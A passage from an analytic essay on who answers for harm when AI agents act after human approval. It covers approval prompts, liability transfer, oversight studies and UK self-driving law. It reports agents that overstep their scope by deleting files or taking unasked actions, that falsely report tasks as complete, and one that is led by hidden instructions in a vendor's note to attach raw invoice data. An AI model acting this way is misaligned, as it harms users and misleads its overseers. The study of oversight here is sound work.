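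But a role also creates duties for other people. Baum and colleagues hold that deployers and suppliers have moral duties much like their legal ones under the AI Act's articles on oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Otherwise it may give them "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". By this standard, the office manager didn't become an overseer just because a window appeared on her screen.

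Even a willing approver may not have accepted the particular risk that led to the harm. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) distinguishes the perspective of one user from that of a designer who controls the behaviour of many agents. Suppose a supplier lets its agent delete files whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Across a million customers, the time saved will almost certainly outweigh the occasional disaster, so the supplier can reasonably consider only the average outcome. But a small firm with only one set of customer records might reasonably give up a lot of saved time to avoid even a tiny chance of losing them.

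Thoma sees something unfair in holding users responsible for choices that they had no design control over and that make sense only from the designer's perspective. This is a good objection to the argument from consent, because people can agree to use an agent without knowing how much risk to their files it will accept to save them time. The objection is weaker if the supplier offers a cautious setting and explains what it does, since a user who turns it off has chosen to take the risk.

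*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single party controls the chain from developer to user, so putting the full regulatory burden on one of them makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This argument counts against putting the full burden on suppliers as well as on users.

### The demand that someone answer

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what an autonomous agent does, though some people who accept all these excuses will still feel that somebody has to be. If an agent causes an outcome, the only candidates for responsibility are its developers, its user and the AI itself. Each seems to lack something that responsibility requires, so there is a responsibility gap.

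A person can formally approve something without understanding it, so approval doesn't prove that they had the control Sparrow's user lacked. It is therefore not enough to reverse Sparrow's argument and blame the approver by elimination, on the grounds that somebody must be responsible, the AI can't be and the developers never saw the folder. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes approval without understanding in software teams that put code written by agents through their usual approval process.

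The backwards argument also assumes that only the approver can be held responsible, which Thoma notes is contested. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* favours a reply from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who treats people and AI systems as partners, with the people supervising. On this view, users can be held responsible for some things they didn't personally do, but so can developers, because they also design and supervise the agents. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) similarly proposes "shared responsibilization" for medical AI.

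Baum and colleagues separate the duty to answer for a harm from blame for it. Their main example is a researcher whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. Approving every action would use up the time the agent was meant to save. She might also still miss a problem, because each declined meeting could look reasonable even if most of the people turned away over a week were students who needed her supervision.

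Baum and colleagues want the person overseeing an agent to exercise control before it starts. She sets out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. If something goes wrong within the scope of her role, she owes the affected people an account, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with legal offences that require no intention or negligence.

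In her account, she might justify what happened by showing that the agent was right to decline those meetings. Or she might admit that the instructions were inadequate but excuse herself by showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to making a person answer for a harm she couldn't foresee, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had one earlier, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. Their reply is persuasive when the person designed the arrangement. It is fair to ask a researcher who sends an agent into other people's inboxes to explain what it did there.

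The argument is much less persuasive for someone who only clicks to approve. The office manager didn't choose the agent, set its permissions or arrange the backups, so she could take few precautions. Her boss and the freelancer each had the chance to do all of those things. She does owe her colleagues an honest account of what she saw and why she approved the deletion. "I had a file name and I can't read code" is a complete answer, and it helps whoever has to prevent the next deletion.

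The freelancer's answer depends on what the agent was allowed to do:

- If the freelancer set sensible limits, kept backups and reviewed the agent's work, but an unforeseeable fault destroyed the records anyway, the freelancer owes the clients an explanation and deserves no blame.
- If the freelancer gave the agent unlimited access and never looked at what it did, blame is appropriate.
- If the freelancer prohibited deletions and the software failed to enforce this, the supplier has to answer for that failure.

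Several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which a larger slice for one party leaves less for the others. A jury that divides damages by percentage has to make the shares add up to 100, but the freelancer's carelessness doesn't make the supplier any less morally responsible.

The weak point is the separation between having to explain a decision and being blamed for it. The German loan officers owed customers only explanations, yet they invented reasons to protect their standing. An employee who has to explain a deletion to her boss may struggle to tell an inquiry from an accusation. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that written instructions and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre". Their analysis of responsibility covers only one person supervising one or more agents and leaves out institutions,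 so it fits the freelancer better than the office manager's firm.

### What the approver agreed to

An agent may also treat an approval as broader than the person meant it. Suppose the office manager approves a script that removes duplicates from one folder, and the agent takes this as permission to clean up every folder it can reach. The log may show her approval just before all the deletions, even though she had some control over only the first. Similarly, Nikolay Tolochko had given general permission for the work, but he never agreed to delete the file that was then lost.

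How responsible she is should depend on what she could reasonably have expected her approval to allow. If she typed "do whatever you need to", she gave broad permission and has less reason to complain. If she approved a named script for a named folder, she could expect the agent to ask again before moving on to another folder, as a human assistant would have.

People can't assume that an agent will respect such limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but that agents don't reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owner. According to Baum and colleagues' summary of these live tests, agents obeyed people who didn't own them and reported tasks as complete when they weren't. Approvers may rely on such false reports. If someone approves "delete the old copies" after the agent falsely reports a successful backup, then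 by Devitt's rule they aren't to blame for the loss unless they ignored a reason to doubt the report.

### Measuring the human's share

All of these judgments depend on how much difference the human made. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer, tried to quantify this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018; final journal version 2020). They measure how much of the outcome remains uncertain once we know everything the machine did.

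They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions you would need, on average, to find out what happened if you asked them as efficiently as possible. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 1,024 equally likely options has 10 bits, because each question can halve the possibilities and ten halvings leave one. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits. If outcome z has probability p(z), the formula is:

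H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Let Z be the action that the whole system carries out, and Y the machine's information, analysis and choice. The human's share of causal responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. The share is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing the machine's part does not reduce the uncertainty about the action.

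Suppose an agent picks one of 1,024 equally likely actions, and a human approves 99 percent of them regardless of which it is. Once we know what the agent proposed, we are uncertain only about whether the human approved it:

H(Z | Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Without knowing the proposal, we would also have to find out which action ran, which takes another 10 bits in the 99 percent of cases where one did:

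H(Z) ≈ 0.08 + 0.99 × 10 ≈ 9.98 bits

The human's share is 0.08 / 9.98, or about 0.8 percent. Although this person can block any action, they make almost no difference to what the system does.

Douer and Meyer found something similar when they modelled a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human. In their example, where a fifth of the objects were targets, the human's share fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling them apart, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The model assumes a perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is, so the human's share is low because they sensibly rely on a more accurate machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

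But the number depends heavily on how we describe the outcome. Suppose we record only that the agent proposed something and whether it was executed or blocked. The agent always proposes execution, so we can't learn anything about the result from its part. H(Z | Y) and H(Z) are then both 0.08 bits, and the same human scores 100 percent.

Other approvers reveal a further problem:

| How the human decides | Share if we record which action ran | Share if we record only "executed" or "blocked" |
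|---|---|---|
| Approves 99 percent at random | 0.8% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin for each request | 17% | 100% |
| Reads every request and always blocks the same ten dangerous actions | 0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0% | Undefined (0 divided by 0) |

In the detailed version, the careful reader scores 0 percent because her decisions follow predictably from what the agent proposes, while the coin-tosser scores 17 percent because nobody can predict the coin. The measure counts unpredictability as a human contribution even when it is useless, and a good rule applied consistently adds nothing to the score. In the weapon example, good judgment does raise the human's share, because the human sees information that the machine lacks. An approver who sees only what the agent shows her has no extra information to use.

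The measure is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older one that applies to a single event and gives each party a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's choice made a difference. The office manager's rejection would have stopped the deletion without any other change, so N is 0 and she scores 1, the maximum. She can therefore have almost no influence on what the agent generally does and still have decided whether it deleted the records, which is the event her critics will naturally point to.

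A low share in the detailed version is good evidence against a company's claim that its staff make the decisions, unless the staff are careful readers following a fixed rule. Douer and Meyer hope the measure will help protect people from unjustified liability in such cases. But it can't show whether a particular person deserves blame. If the office manager and the developer both approve 99 percent of requests at random, both score 0.8 percent, even though she couldn't judge the scripts and he didn't bother to.

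*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) accepts this limit in its proposal to calculate responsibility from an agent's records. The scores also depend on human decisions about what each person could foresee, had authority over and was obliged to do, and people must make and document those decisions before the agent goes into use. If the office manager's firm had tried to write down what she could foresee, it would have discovered before the agent deleted anything that she couldn't read code.

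## Whether confirmation prompts prevent harm or mainly move liability

A confirmation prompt gives the approver a chance to stop a harmful action. If the approver allows the action, the prompt also gives the supplier and the deployer someone to blame. Most prompts both prevent some harm and move some liability. How much they do of each depends on how many harmful actions approvers catch and on who would have been liable without the prompt.

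### Separating the two effects

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which would each cause $10,000 in harm. Without a confirmation prompt, the harm totals $200,000. With a prompt, the approver stops 3 of the 20, and the harm falls to $170,000. The other 17 harmful actions go ahead, each with a person's approval in the log.

Suppose also that the supplier would have paid for all the losses without the prompt and pays for none with it. The supplier saves $200,000, but only $30,000 of this comes from preventing harm. The other $170,000 is liability transfer, because those losses still happen and somebody else bears them.

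More generally, let H be the harm without a prompt, c the share of it that approvers prevent, and t the share of the remaining harm that the supplier escapes paying for because someone clicked "approve":

Harm prevented = c × H

Liability transferred = t × (1 − c) × H

| Harmful actions stopped | Harm prevented | Transferred if the supplier escapes all the rest | Transferred if it escapes a quarter of the rest |
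|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $190,000 | $47,500 |
| 15% | $30,000 | $170,000 | $42,500 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| 90% | $180,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

Preventing harm and shifting liability save the supplier equal amounts when c = t / (1 + t), where c is the share of harmful actions that approvers stop and t is the share of liability for the remaining harm that the supplier escapes. If the supplier escapes all of that liability, approvers have to stop more than half of the harmful actions for prevention to account for most of its saving. If it escapes a quarter, they have to stop more than 20 percent.

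Assuming that the supplier would otherwise have paid for everything favours the critics of prompts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already make users responsible for what an agent does, whether or not they approved it, and cap what the company owes. Suppose the supplier would have paid for only 10 percent of the harm, or $20,000, and pays nothing if there is a prompt. Everyone else would bear $180,000 without the prompt and $170,000 with it, so they are $10,000 better off even though approvers catch only 3 in 20 harmful actions. When a prompt removes all of the supplier's liability, it leaves everyone else better off if the catch rate is higher than the share the supplier would have paid.

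When a contract has already shifted financial liability, a confirmation prompt can do little to change who pays. The prompt can still matter when outsiders sue, since they never accepted the contract's terms, and it can still shift blame, which contracts don't limit.

### How many harmful actions approvers stop

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often users of the company's coding agent catch a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

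Other researchers have found much higher rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve each action stopped 59.6 percent of this overreach and approved 94.1 percent of the actions the tasks required.

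*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the design of the confirmation prompt. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no sign that the file contains raw invoice rows.

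Eighty volunteers each saw one of four prompts. The simplest had a short description of the action. The most elaborate included the user's original restriction and the consequence, in this case that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw that prompt still had to decide whether this was allowed.

| Study | Approvers | How common the bad requests were | Share stopped |
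|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simple prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from how common the bad requests were. Someone who has just rejected two requests out of five has good reason to read the sixth, whereas Anthropic's testers might see fifty harmless commands first. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", which are easier to judge than a command. Real approvers, like the testers, usually see few bad requests. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for replacing the prompts.

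Some of the actions that Yan counts as overreach weren't harmful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. If the airport call is excluded, participants stopped 68 percent of the overreach.

The better prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and the share of legitimate requests that volunteers rejected from 8 percent to 14 percent. Over 1,000 requests, the extra time comes to nearly five hours, which is worthwhile if it prevents another $60,000 of harm but not if hardly anything the agent proposes is dangerous. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts did nearly as well, and the remaining difference could be due to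 chance.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent.

They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't show it. In the worked example, a perfect approver would reject the 20 harmful actions and approve the other 980, for an approval rate of 98 percent. An approver with a rate of 97 percent rejects 30 actions, which could include all 20 harmful ones or none.

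A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is tired or bored, because software that never gets tired can also approve nearly everything. OpenAI has a separate AI agent that reviews requests by its coding agent, Codex, to do something outside its sandbox. On OpenAI's internal traffic, the reviewing agent approved 99.1 percent of these requests.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They often do so just because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. But it suggests that they read what the agent shows them when they have an opinion about it.

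### The case that prompts mainly move liability

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers might want a person involved in an automated decision. These include correcting errors, having someone to hold liable, slowing the system down, preserving a job, and showing that somebody did something about the risk. One person can serve several of these purposes, but serving one well doesn't mean serving another well. The office manager, for example, was very easy to blame for the agent's errors even though she could hardly correct them.

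Crootof and colleagues argue that liability rules often reward a company for adding a person to oversee an AI system, whether or not that person is effective. The person needs only "enough nominal control" to make it seem right to hold them liable. Companies can also be rewarded with lighter regulation. In the United States, software that advises health professionals can escape regulation as a medical device if its makers intend the professionals to be able to review the basis for its recommendations. Because the test is the makers' intent, the software can qualify even if busy doctors don't review anything.

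In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that most research shows people can't do the checking these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make agencies feel safe adopting flawed systems, and that they shift accountability from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

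Green's best example is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief agreed that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly. But their superiors had chosen a tool that was nearly always wrong, and having a human check made that choice easier to defend.

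Kroll and colleagues expect the same in hospitals. They say that if a chatbot recommends a medicine a patient shouldn't take, people will blame the nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot.

Green goes further and claims that oversight would reduce the accountability of leaders and vendors even if it worked. He is partly right, because when approvers stop 90 percent of the harm, the supplier can still avoid paying for the remaining $20,000. But most people would accept somewhat less accountability in return for $180,000 less harm, unless the system itself was unjust. Green has such systems in mind, including police facial recognition, which he thinks governments should ban however accurate it becomes. There is no comparable objection to a coding agent that tidies folders.

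Green's evidence also concerns a harder task than approving an agent's actions. A judge who reviews a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has to outguess a system that governments adopted because it predicts better than judges. Someone approving a script needs to know facts, such as whether it will delete the customer records, which the supplier could often show on the screen. Green's warning about where accountability goes therefore applies more to agents than his pessimism about human oversight does.

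### The case that prompts protect people

A weak human check can still prevent a lot of harm. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found it wrong 93 percent of the time when it acted alone and 44 percent of the time when a person reviewed the case. A 44 percent error rate is appalling, and the two sets of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably spared many people a false accusation. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that a human reviewer had caught and refused a serious unsanctioned action by an agent it was testing.

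Approvers also know things that software can't look up. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended partly on risk and partly on whether the action fitted the task they had in mind. For example, an agent may have permission to delete a folder that its user never meant it to touch.

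In Anthropic's own tests, its automatic check let through 17 percent of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. The figure is rough because the test used only 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history, and only that person knows. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, which means that prompts had stopped those actions in real work.

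People also have a right to decide what happens to their own money, files and messages, even if they decide badly. Yan let 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never" for 81 percent of the rules. But when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. As a result, they blocked less of it than people who had to approve every action, and they had approved 90 percent of the overreach that went ahead.

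If one of these participants knowingly buys $12 of travel insurance and regrets it, nobody has unfairly moved the loss to them. But this defence of prompts holds only if the person made a decision. The insurance prompt stated what the assistant would buy and for how much, far more than the office manager learned from a file name.

### Suppliers that replace prompts with automatic checks

Suppliers are removing many of the prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the customer had chosen otherwise. In this mode, software reviews the agent's riskier actions, lets the safe ones proceed and blocks the rest. In October Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, and OpenAI says sessions using it stop for human approval about 200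 times less often.

If suppliers valued prompts mainly as a legal shield, they would be reluctant to remove them, so their removal is decent evidence against that view. It isn't strong evidence, because suppliers' terms protect them with or without a click, and they lose little by removing it. They also benefit when users are interrupted less. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review. Many users were also already avoiding the prompts, as a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

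Safety is a good reason too, if Anthropic's figures are roughly right. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed 116, and adding a human would have caught only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. In the worked example, a catch rate of 89 percent would cut the harm from $200,000 to $22,000. Even if customers bore all of that, they would lose far less than the $170,000 that remained with the prompt.

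Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people who insist on manual approval may be working on riskier systems.

Suppose the automatic check fails and the agent deletes a live database. Nobody approved the deletion, and the software that wrongly allowed it belongs to the supplier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature changes who reviews a request but not the limits on the agent. Responsibility would naturally move to the supplier along with the reviewing. Crootof and colleagues mention a precedent in medicine, where IDx-DR, a system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor, is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason.

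Coding agents haven't followed it. Under Anthropic's terms the user remains responsible, and the company advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible advice, but after an accident it also gives people a new reason to blame the customer, for not having switched auto mode off. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, thinks people do a poor job of approving actions when they do it repeatedly, yet he accepts a similar rule for himself. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility", he says in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). That is fair for an expert who chose and configured the agent, but it would be harsh on an office manager whose employer made those decisions.

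Fewer prompts can also be more dangerous for the person who answers them. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Like a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected, the user has had little to do for a long stretch and then takes over when the software can't cope. If the prompt doesn't mention the earlier blocks, the log could later show that the user approved something the supplier's own software had refused.

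### Intended and unintended transfer

Prompts can move liability by design or by accident. A supplier may add or keep a prompt because the user's approval will help in a dispute, whether or not the prompt prevents harm. Liability can also move without anyone planning it, as when an engineer adds a prompt hoping that users will catch mistakes, and a spokesperson later points out that the user clicked "approve".

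Deliberate and accidental transfers of liability look the same from the outside. The approver is no better off if the transfer was accidental, so the distinction matters mainly for judging the supplier. Emails in which managers discuss the prompt as legal cover would justify a much harsher judgment, and perhaps punitive damages. Without such emails, it is safer to assume that most transfers are unintended. Crootof and colleagues' argument about incentives doesn't depend on bad intentions, because a company that benefits from adding a useless approver has little reason to check whether the approver is useless.

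A supplier that shifts liability to its customers unintentionally can come to do so knowingly once it learns how often people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic now has evidence that people stop about one in seven. It published that evidence and changed its default, as a company interested in prevention would. But if Anthropic, or another supplier that has read the study, defends itself by arguing that a customer's click shows careful judgment, it can no longer claim that it didn't know how unreliable those approvals are.

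### Telling prevention from transfer

Since motives are hard to see, it is better to look at how a supplier treats its prompts.

**Does the supplier measure what the prompts catch?** Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An approval rate doesn't show whether prompts do this. A supplier can find out by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did, if it also counts the harmless requests that people refuse. A company that has sold prompts as a safeguard for years without testing them probably doesn't depend on them to prevent harm.

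**Can the approver understand the request and refuse it?** Understanding is easy to test by asking people what will happen if they approve. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a simple prompt answered 57 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for those whose prompt stated the consequence. Approvers also need a practical way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't attempt the same deletion again with a slightly different command.

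A system that asks for confirmation of every harmless command, but not of a deletion hidden inside a script, produces many approvals and little protection. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. A supplier could design prompts in a similar way, asking rarely and only about actions that users can't undo or that affect other people.

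Suppose someone reads a confirmation prompt carefully, has the skills the supplier could expect of its customers, and approves a harmful action because nothing on the screen suggested danger. If the supplier has to pay for such mistakes, its prompts save it money only when they prevent harm. If it pays for nothing that a person has approved, it saves $200,000 in the worked example whether approvers stop one harmful action or eighteen, so it has no financial reason to show the office manager more than a file name.

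## Ways of allocating accountability

Making suppliers pay for mistakes that a careful approver couldn't have caught is only one way to divide the consequences. Every scheme has to settle who pays the victim, who has a reason to prevent the next harm, and what the approver still owes. The landscaper, which spent $40,000 rebuilding its accounts, mostly wants compensation, while the agent's other users care more about prevention.

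### Placing the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A party that expects to pay for accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose an agent's mistakes cause an expected loss of $20,000 for every 1,000 actions. Careful human review costs $3,000 in staff time and prevents half the loss. An automatic check, which only the supplier can build, costs $1,000 and prevents 70 percent of it.

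| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Human review | $3,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Automatic check | $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | $4,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

Review produces a net gain of $7,000 and the check produces $13,000, so the supplier is the cheapest cost avoider. If the supplier has to pay for the losses, it will build the check to save money. If customers have to pay, they will review everything at $3,000 a time, and the supplier will have little reason to build something better. In theory the customers could pool their money to pay for the check, but an office with three employees is unlikely to organise this.

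Once the check is running, also having people review all 1,000 actions costs $3,000 and avoids $3,000 in expected losses if they catch half of what the check misses. At the 5 percent rate in Anthropic's experiment, review would avoid only about $300. Reviewing fewer actions makes more sense. If 100 of the actions carry $4,800 of the remaining risk, reviewing only those costs $300 and avoids $2,400 if people catch half of that risk.

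The answer reverses when only the user knows the decisive fact. Suppose the agent is clearing out client files more than seven years old, and some of them are evidence in a lawsuit that only the office manager has heard about. Nothing in the folder shows this. The supplier's check still costs $1,000 but now avoids only 5 percent of the $20,000 loss, so it breaks even. Asking her "Does anyone still need these clients' files?" before each batch costs $300 in total and avoids 90 percent of the loss, a net gain of $17,700. If she says no without thinking, the loss should fall on her side, which in practice means her firm.

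But the agent has to ask her that question. If the prompt shows only a file name, she has no reason to mention the lawsuit, so the supplier remains the cheapest avoider until it improves the prompt. The party that should pay can therefore change from one request to the next, even with the same agent and approver.

When an agent deletes data, the firm using it is a third candidate for accountability, because keeping its own backup was probably the cheapest precaution for any one customer. Across a million customers, the supplier could still prevent such losses at a lower total cost by moving deleted files to a recoverable folder, but a court would need to know what that costs.

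Courts rarely have such figures. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested the simpler question of who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That usually favours holding the supplier liable for the design of its prompts, since it can test them on thousands of people. Neither version determines who deserves blame. Rafaela Vasquez was at fault for looking away from the road even if Uber could have prevented the crash more cheaply.

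### British rules for cars that drive themselves

Britain has passed a law that protects the person in the driving seat of an authorised car while it drives itself. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person is the "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car runs a red light. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The government must name the company responsible for each car on a public register, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

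The immunity has limits. The car can issue a "transition demand", an instruction to take over within a set period. The immunity generally ends when that period does, but only if the demand met the requirements under which the car was authorised. The Act also doesn't protect someone who leaves the car badly parked, doesn't pay a toll, or tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't allowed to.

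People who take over from the car in a bad situation keep some legal protection. If the car caused the problem before the handover, they commit an offence only if their own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Newspaper coverage of Flight 447 made no similar allowance for its pilots.

All of this concerns criminal offences. An earlier Act, from 2018, deals with compensation. The insurer pays the victim promptly, without waiting to resolve any dispute with the manufacturer over the software, and can then try to recover the money from the company responsible.

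Nobody can yet say how well the immunity works. The government plans to put the Act into effect in 2027, under its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, but those rules cover only who may run a service.

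For AI agents, the most useful part of the Act is the transition demand. A confirmation prompt is also a handover, and at present responsibility tends to move to the approver as soon as the prompt appears. Under a rule modelled on the Act, responsibility would move only if the prompt met a standard, for example by listing the files and giving the approver time to check them. The office manager's prompt would not meet that standard. If a person started getting prompts because the automatic check had repeatedly blocked the agent, that person would also not be responsible for what the agent had already done.

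The comparison has a serious weakness, because the Act protects only people in cars that a regulator has authorised to drive without human monitoring. It would not have protected Vasquez or George McGee, the Tesla driver in Key Largo, because both were supposed to supervise the car. Most people who approve agents' actions are also expected to supervise, and no regulator authorises office agents to work unsupervised. Testing whether a car can handle a motorway is already hard, and testing a coding agent would be harder because it might be asked to do nearly anything a computer can do.

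People who claim the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. An approver with a similar defence would need to prove what was on her screen, which she can't do if the log records only her click.

A related British rule may be easier to copy. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that, from 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict how companies market driver-assistance systems, apparently to separate them clearly from cars that need no supervision. A similar rule could stop a supplier from advertising an AI agent as autonomous while its terms require the customer to supervise everything the agent does.

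### Liability that rises with autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, applies the British approach to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, what they can access, and whether the user or the system decides when and how to act. At levels 1 and 2, the user supervises narrow tasks and bears most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to developers and the companies that build the agent into other products. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers bear much more of the liability.

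The principle is reasonable, because people should answer for less when they control less. The brief also recommends compulsory logs and insurance that pays victims first, so the landscaper could be paid without first having to work out the agent's level.

Confirmation prompts create a problem for this scale. If the user must approve each step, the user formally decides when the agent acts, which points to a lower level. A supplier could therefore reduce its liability by adding prompts that nobody understands. The brief says that responsibility should return to users at a handover if they are "able (and required) to intervene". For the scale to work, courts would have to examine whether users were actually able to intervene, not just whether they were required to.

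The freelancer who switched off all the prompts presents the opposite problem. Switching them off made the agent more autonomous, which would move liability towards the supplier, even if the freelancer had carelessly given the agent the only copy of a client's records. Interface partly addresses this by proposing that users have explicit duties when they configure an agent.

*Acting with AI* (2026) classifies interactions between users and agents, not the agents themselves. In "pure tool use", the user directs the work, and ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies. In "collaborative planning", the user and the agent plan the work together, and the paper draws on the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless advice. In "autonomous drift", the agent departs from what the user wanted.

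The paper's treatment of drift draws partly on an old rule about employees. An employer is usually liable for harm a delivery driver causes during a small detour to buy lunch, but usually not if the driver has abandoned the round to visit a friend in another city. Courts call the second kind of trip a frolic. If an agent deletes customer records when asked to remove duplicates, that is arguably a frolic, so strict product liability would tend to move the loss from the user to the supplier.

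This suits the office manager better than a fixed level would, because it starts from what she asked for. But the supplier would say that she joined the plan when she approved the script. This is the same dispute about nominal approval, since it depends on whether clicking on a file name counts as planning together.

### Strict liability for suppliers or deployers

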